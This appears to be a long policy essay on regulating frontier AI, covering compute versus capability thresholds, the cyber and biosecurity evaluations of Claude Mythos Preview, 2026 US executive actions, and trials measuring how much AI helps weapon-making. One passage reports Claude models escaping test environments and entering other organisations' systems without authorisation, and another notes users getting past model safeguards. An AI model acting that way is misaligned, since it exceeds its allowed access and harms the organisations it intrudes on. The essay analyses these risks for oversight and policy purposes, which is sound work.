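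The reply is convincing about models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, as long as the duties are light. If the only duty is to publish a report, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some staff time. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its limited scope, although it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and a rough selection is probably good enough for that. The same selection would be much harder to defend if the models it covered needed an export licence or were banned from release, and Sacks's complaint would then be stronger.

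The reply does not help with models below the threshold, because they never reach the second test, however careful that test is. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring in many of the efficient chatbots, but a biological model at 5 × 10^23 would still fall below it by a factor of 20.

According to oaoage, Anthropic suggests combining measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would describe general-purpose models much better than compute does, but like compute, they would not identify narrow biological tools. To cover those tools, a law needs a separate entry based on their training data or capabilities, like the one in the 2023 order.

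### What breadth does to screening

Breadth also causes trouble for a company that screens requests to a general-purpose model, even if its detector is excellent, because of the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a model 1 billion requests, of which 1 in a million, or 1,000 in total, is harmful. A detector that recognises 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones would catch 990 harmful requests, but it would also flag about 1 million innocent ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would point to a harmful request. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 83,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 45 people.

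Now suppose the company first sorts requests by subject and runs the detector only on those on high-risk subjects, such as engineering viruses or writing exploits. That leaves 1 million requests, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

| What the company screens | Requests screened | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 billion | 990 | about 1 million | 0.1% |
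| High-risk subjects | 1 million | 891 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| High-risk subjects, with ten times the rate of false alarms | 1 million | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |

The company catches 99 fewer harmful requests but flags about a thousandth as many innocent ones. Checking every flag would take about 160 hours. To get similar odds while screening everything, it would need a detector with about one false alarm in a million.

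The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because innocent requests about viruses come largely from biologists and look much more like harmful requests than recipe questions do. The detector will therefore make more mistakes, but even then one in twelve flagged requests is harmful.

Narrowing the screening means missing the 100 harmful requests that the sorting step doesn't catch. Some of these may come from the most skilful attackers, who know how to disguise a question about a pathogen as one about something else. Whether narrowing is worthwhile also depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If the model only declines to answer, most users will never notice a million mistakes in a billion requests, but if each flag leads to an investigation or a report to the police, that many mistakes make screening everything unworkable.

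This arithmetic supports part of the dilution view. Attention is limited, and a control works better when it concentrates on the few subjects where serious harm is possible. But a company can focus its screening on those subjects without a narrower legal definition of the model, since a general-purpose model covers them along with many others. Screening does require the company to see the requests. Someone who runs a biological sequence model on their own computer sends no requests to a provider, so neither a broad nor a narrow screen would catch them.

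## The case that generality amplifies the danger and calls for review before release

A general-purpose model can acquire dangerous skills that its developer never set out to give it. Some people conclude that generality makes dual-use problems worse, and that somebody should test the most capable models before the public can use them. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Developers make a general-purpose model better at broad skills, such as programming and reasoning, and dangerous skills can improve along with them.
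2. Because nobody aims at the dangerous skills, it is hard to predict which ones will appear, in which subject, or how soon.
3. A single release gives millions of people everything the model can do, in computer security, biology and other fields at once.
4. Withdrawing the model later does not undo an attack or bring back weights that people have copied.
5. The control should therefore come before release, and it should depend on what the model can do in tests.

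Older controls rarely had to deal with abilities that nobody intended. A valve has a bellows seal because an engineer put one there, and the developer's intent also matters under US export law. Supporters of this view want a capability threshold, a trigger based on a model's test results. It would apply regardless of whether the developer intended the ability or how much computation the training took.

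### Mythos Preview's skill at hacking

The main evidence that models can gain skills their developers did not seek is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The model's system card, also from Anthropic, reports a large jump in scores on many benchmarks, which fits that explanation.

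Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find attacks overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

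The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The institute thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model.

| Test | Tester | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
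|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | Anthropic | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of fully patched open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | Anthropic | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed on the simulated network | AI Security Institute | 16 | 22 |
| Attempts that captured the whole network | AI Security Institute | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

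Both sets of tests were easier than real attacks. The Firefox exploits ran against a test version without the browser's sandbox, which normally restricts what an intruder can reach. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

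Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. In a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some comparisons that showed a tie had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

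The index mostly measures exploit writing, and Epoch AI is less sure about the ability to find flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than in an average period of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to help selected companies search their software, so they may have found more only because they looked harder. At curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concludes that the model's cyber skills are more than hype.

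These results show clearly that the model was good at hacking, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic didn't aim for that skill. Only Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do. Writing an exploit is also a kind of programming, which Anthropic was certainly trying to improve, so the skill was close to what the model was trained for. A sudden gain in a subject far from anything the developer had trained for would be much stronger evidence that a skill can emerge unintended.

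The evidence for unpredictability is mixed too. The AI Security Institute had tracked a rise in models' hacking skills since 2023, so specialists knew which subject to test, but they were less able to predict the timing. A month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A government that had planned its defences around the trend would have been about seven months late. Mythos Preview is therefore a good argument for testing every new frontier model in fields that already cause concern, but a weaker one for expecting danger in fields nobody has thought of.

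### Why the timing of a release matters

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, because improvements that help a model exploit flaws also help it repair them. They worry about the period before defenders catch up. Mythos Preview took less than a day and under $2,000 to turn publicly known flaws in Linux into a program that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many organisations take much longer than a day to install a patch.

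Anthropic therefore first gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release.

The case for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. But even when a provider withdraws a hosted model, attackers keep any exploits they have already obtained, so the harm a review could prevent depends on how much attackers could do in the first days or weeks after release.

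A review at release can also come too late. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Preventing such accidents requires controls on testing.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government adopted part of this reasoning in a June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

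The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, so this period comes before even a limited release like Project Glasswing. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

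The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Much of the rest concerns defence. The order set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. People who favour resilience over restrictions on models could support nearly all of these measures.

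A test-based threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, though developers learn the result only after training. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also can't check whether officials have set the threshold sensibly or applied it evenly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the order, calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

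The government finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

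The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 for only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse, given that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

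People with quite different politics share this reading. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as involuntary approval before release, and complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements. A company that wants to comply therefore cannot know in advance which safeguards will satisfy officials.

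### Rasser's graded remedies

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, thinks the government had too few options in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release, with checks by outside evaluators and written findings. Congress would separately give the government power to act on those findings, because an evaluator without legal authority would leave officials relying on export law again.

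The remedy would depend on how serious the problem was:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) | A patch, followed by monitoring |
| A moderate increase in the ability to misuse the model | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
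| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If a credible and urgent threat emerged after release, the agency could carry out a 72-hour review and then order a temporary remedy. It would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review its decisions.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak, against results it already had from the review before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's existing testing body, has done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers to test models before deployment. But it has only about 30 staff and has received about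 $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

Graded remedies fit hosted models best. They don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the agency would have to rely on the review before release.

### Amodei's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models. He compared them to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk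 in one of these areas.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic earlier asked only for transparency laws because nobody then knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers.

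In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because these measures would apply while a model was still inside the company, they could address dangers that a review just before release would miss. Amodei opposes a general pause.

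Congress has not adopted the plan. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but that its prospects may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

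OpenAI published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for describing federal preemption, which would override state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would run the assessments. A law requiring developers to pass a test has little content until somebody writes the test and decides what counts as a pass.

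### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
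- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers biology and chemistry and applies during training. But it is also weaker, since it sets no capability threshold, requires no government testing, and creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start".

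The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The Accord's value will depend heavily on how demanding those standards are and whether the auditors can publish what they find.

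### Abilities that tests miss

Tests before release can give false reassurance. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI notes that the institute later saw the model complete it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's results on the company network were also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with more money might get further.

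Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at an attack, a tester who makes ten independent attempts will see no success about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker can keep trying and will succeed, on average, once in every 20 attempts. Rare successes may be enough to do serious harm if attempts take little time or money and the victim doesn't notice the failures.

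Testers can reduce these errors by examining the version the developer will release, making many attempts, spending as much on them as a serious attacker would, and setting the threshold below the level they fear. They can also test again after release, once users have found better ways to direct the model. Rasser's emergency review would give the government a way to act on what testers learn.

Testers also have to replace old tests. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's existing benchmarks that they could no longer measure much improvement, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether it could find unknown flaws in real software, where it could not have memorised the answers. A government benchmark will need similar updating, and outside researchers will find it harder to help if the benchmark is classified.

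An ability missed in testing shows that a pass does not prove a model is safe, but it is not a strong reason to skip testing. Without a review, the public would have received the same model with even less information about it. The missed ability is more dangerous if officials or hospitals relax their other defences because the model passed.

### Fields that a cyber benchmark leaves out

The June order's threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon might not meet it. Amodei's answer is to test for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well. The urgency of the biological tests depends partly on how much general-purpose models add to what specialised tools already provide.

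Even a longer fixed list may leave out the next dangerous skill if such skills are hard to predict subject by subject. Amodei prefers to write rules for dangers that are already visible and to be ready to add others quickly. That is sensible policy, but it relies on people recognising a danger in time, which they may fail to do if models develop skills that nobody sought.

Regulators could instead use a broad measure to choose which models to test, then test them in many fields. Amodei's June proposal chooses them by compute, so it has the same gaps as other compute thresholds. Small models built only for biology would still need a separate rule.

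### Favouritism and political pressure

A compulsory review could protect large companies from competition. They can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a month's delay more easily than a start-up can, and they may help to write the tests. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". That suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading developer proposes rules for the whole industry, but it does not show that the rules are wrong.

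Rasser replies that a 30-day review would add little delay because it could run alongside the tests developers already do. Foreign buyers might also trust a model more once it had passed. To limit the industry's influence, Congress would fund the agency instead of charging developers, give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, and accredit several competing evaluators. Leaders would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and the agency would need periodic reauthorisation.

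Those measures would help keep the agency independent, but they would not make a review cheaper for a small developer. A capability threshold could do that if a quick first test were enough to exempt ordinary models from further duties. The full cost would then fall on companies whose models were close to the threshold, and some of those might still be start-ups with very efficient training methods.

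Political misuse is a more immediate worry, because the US government already influences releases under secret rules. The Center for American Progress imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving a rival's. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

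It would keep the power to restrict a model but calls for Congress to define that power and make it temporary, require the government to disclose how it uses the power, and let companies challenge its use in court. Amodei would confine the power to four named risks, and Rasser would require public findings. To show a court that officials had treated it worse than a competitor with the same test results, a company would need to know those results. It may not be able to learn them under the present framework, because both the benchmark and the rules for using it are secret.

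## Do general models add more to weapons capability than specialised tools?

Amodei and others want developers to test whether general-purpose models can help with biological weapons. Such testing makes most sense if these models are a large part of the danger. But scientists also use specialised models trained on molecules, proteins or DNA, and these may add more to what a weapon-maker can do. If so, a review of large language models would miss the main risk, and the lack of rules for biological models would be a serious gap in current AI laws.

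### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) first distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models can explain published science, help with planning and suggest why an experiment failed, so they may let more people cause harm that is already possible. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. These tools mostly help people who are already skilled, and could let them make something worse than any known weapon.

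| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing abilities |
| With design tools | Skilled groups can do worse harm than before | More people can do that worse harm |

Sandbrink mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but still failed to produce a biological weapon. A language model might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, though the cult had other problems. In 2023 Sandbrink considered many of these risks speculative and asked for studies comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

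If general-purpose models add more to weapons capability, a government can concentrate on the few large companies that make them. Specialised tools are harder to control because they come from universities as well as companies, their developers often publish them, and many take too little computing power to reach a compute threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Licensing them all would delay a lot of medical research, so a government would have to pick out the few that could help make a weapon.

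Screening DNA orders works against misuse of both general models and specialised tools, but design tools could weaken it. Suppliers compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, and export lists name those organisms. A harmful design that resembled none of them could get past both the screening and the export lists.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much a tool improves someone's ability to cause harm. Researchers can't measure this by letting people make weapons, so they choose a safe task that needs similar skills. They give the tool to one group, withhold it from another and compare how many people in each group succeed.

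Researchers can report an increase in success rate as a ratio or as a difference, and the two may give opposite impressions. A rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent is a ratio of three, but it adds only 20 successes per 1,000 attempts. A rise from 50 per cent to 70 per cent is a ratio of only 1.4, but it adds 200.

The measured uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. Most trials compare AI with ordinary internet search. Anthropic judges uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might report a small gain every time, even if the total gain had become large.

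Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons closely match Sandbrink's distinction. The first is significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making known weapons. The second is significant help for expert-backed teams in making new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

### Tests of expert knowledge

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models can give practical help with laboratory problems. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Experts averaged about 22 per cent, well above the 6 per cent or so that random guessing would score at most. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

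In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports scores of 57.4 per cent for Mythos Preview and 48.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the test's 279 questions because they need images, and warns against applying its results to the whole test. It also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. Human experts taking that test answered only the questions in their own fields, so their average score does not come from the complete test.

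Other tests require a model to do a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents three tasks that combine biology with software. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps using other programs. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three tasks. The agents were strongest where they could rely on published knowledge and weaker on a task that needed new reasoning.

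There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic asked two experts in chemical weapons defence to probe Mythos Preview, and reports that their opinions matched those of its biology experts. The test had only two participants, no score and no comparison group, so it provides little evidence of how much a general-purpose model would help an attacker.

### Two trials with novices

Two controlled trials with novices, both published in February 2026, gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long task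 each under one of those conditions.

Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests the experts had taken. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information, despite the models' safeguards.

The trial had several weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found some of the public questions online. The novices also had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question. These problems make the exact figure uncertain, but the effect was so large that they probably don't explain all of it.

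*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of novices. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading mid-2025 models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training and no written instructions. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

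| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. But the estimate is imprecise because very few people in either group finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

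Other results slightly favour the models. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was significant among people who attended regularly, and the group succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

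### Why high scores and a small laboratory effect can both be true

Success in a laboratory depends on a series of steps, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 40 per cent chance of planning an experiment correctly and, with a correct plan, a 15 per cent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 6 per cent. A model that doubled the chance of a correct plan would do very well in a written test but would raise the overall chance of success only to 12 per cent. In groups the size of Active Site's, that would mean about nine successes instead of five, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

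Some people concluded from Active Site's laboratory trial that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and find hard to write down, protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that this protection is weak because a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, only expert judgement takes years, and the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Yet only 9 of the trial's 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that a beginner working alone finds even a standard procedure difficult, though one with a supervisor might learn much faster.

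Bad advice from the models explains part of the small effect. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose materials at a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Twelve of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

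The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of them (41 per cent) succeeded. That rate is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But the notebooks show that the models failed at helping people choose materials and a method, where they should have been useful. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

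Novices also don't get the best out of a model. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. METR notes that 40 per cent of participants with AI in the laboratory trial never showed a model a picture, although pictures can help explain why an experiment is failing. A written test supplies a well-framed question, but a novice may not know how to ask one or notice when the answer is wrong.

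A model can answer questions better than a virologist without enabling a beginner to do a virologist's work. The gap between what a model knows and what a beginner can do with its help is probably smaller for cyberattacks, because a hacking agent can do most of the work itself on a computer.

### Trials with trained biologists

Sandbrink expected language models to help mainly less skilled people, but they may help trained people too. Anthropic tested this with biologists who had doctorates but no experience of weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

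| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two fatal errors. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologist seems to have added little in this task.

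Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, indicating that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists found the model good at combining published research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

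The company that sells the model ran these trials, which were small and ended with written plans. They suggest that general-purpose models make trained people faster and somewhat more accurate, but provide little evidence that the models let experts do things they otherwise could not.

An experiment by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, is a partial exception. They had GPT-5 suggest changes to a common laboratory method over several rounds of experiments. Its suggestions improved the method, partly through a new idea. This is far from inventing a weapon, but the model did contribute to practical work that experts already knew how to do.

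Trained people may also be a more realistic threat than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that worried Anthropic. These cases suggest that trials limited to novices leave out an important group. But five cases that one developer noticed don't show how common such use is, and novices may give up before anyone notices them.

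### What specialised tools have produced

In the best-known demonstration of a specialised tool's misuse, Urbina and colleagues in 2022 used a drug-discovery AI model, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them instead. It generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, which adds that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

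Urbina and colleagues showed that a narrow tool with no general ability could design dangerous molecules. But they did not measure how much the tool would help someone make a weapon. Its toxicity predictions can be wrong, and someone would still have to work out how to make the molecules. The OPCW's advisers worry that synthesis-planning software could help with that step.

In biology, a specialised model has produced designs that work. The Arc Institute, a research centre, designed complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) using Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Igiogbe (2026) reports in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that researchers built the most promising designs and saw new viruses reproduce. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that such research is outpacing regulation.

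eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that the viruses were not very novel, because the researchers had used a known one as a starting point. The blogger compares this to training a language model on a collection with 134 copies of one poem, supplying the opening line, and being impressed when it writes something similar. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI can now invent a virus from nothing. It is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker might be satisfied with a variation on something that already exists.

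Nobody can yet say whether general models or specialised tools add more to weapons capability, because researchers have studied them in different ways. The best studies of general models compare people who have the model with people who don't. Demonstrations of specialised tools show what skilled researchers can produce with a tool, but do not measure what they could have done without it.

### General-purpose agents that operate specialised tools

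Sandbrink predicted that the two risks would converge. A language model might let someone operate a design tool in plain English or help them make what the tool had designed. Eventually it might design better than the specialised tools. Agents make the first possibility much more practical, because they can install a tool, run it, read the results and try again.

Researchers have only recently begun to test language models and biological tools together. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) notes that most earlier assessments examined only one or the other. It introduces a test that splits a protein-design project into stages and scores an agent at each one. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) call for targeted tests of agents' design abilities.

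*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) reports the clearest comparison, in which agents first proposed designs unaided and then worked over several rounds with specialised tools. Their average score for biosecurity risk rose from 0.359 to 0.475, an increase of about a third. Models that started with lower scores tended to gain more, and results converged towards a limit set by the tools. The tools helped much less when they did not measure the property the agent was trying to improve, although most models still made some progress.

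This fits Sandbrink's picture quite well, because the agent makes a tool easier to use, while the tool limits what the agent can achieve. *Building Barricades* (2026) similarly lists the scarcity of open-source design tools and well-organised data among the barriers to misuse of agents, though it says people could overcome them in the coming decade. Both studies tested designs only on computers, so an agent that scored well might still have produced designs that would fail in a laboratory.

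But an agent may not always need a specialised tool that somebody else has built. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a small set of measurements of harmless-looking genetic sequences, without revealing where the sequences came from. The model had to work out how sequence affected function, predict the function of other sequences and design better ones. Doing this well meant building a small specialised model from the data. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given the same task to 57 people with experience of machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average score was higher than the scores of three quarters of them at both prediction and design, though it did not match the best person at either.

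Agents therefore weaken the distinction between general models and specialised tools without removing it. A general-purpose model can now operate specialised tools and build simple ones, so a government cannot assume that only experts will benefit from a published design tool. The quality of the tools and data still limits the results, at least in these tests, so the evidence does not support controlling only general-purpose models. Controls on the most dangerous tools would remain useful even if every attacker had a capable agent.

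### The trial that could settle the question

A better trial would compare the two kinds of AI on the same task. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups: internet only, internet plus a general-purpose model, internet plus specialised design tools, and internet plus both. They would run the trial separately with novices and with trained biologists, use harmless materials, and judge success by whether the finished product worked.

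| Possible result | Where controls would do most good |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models help both novices and experts, and design tools add little | General-purpose models |
| Design tools greatly improve experts' results, with or without a general-purpose model | The most dangerous design tools |
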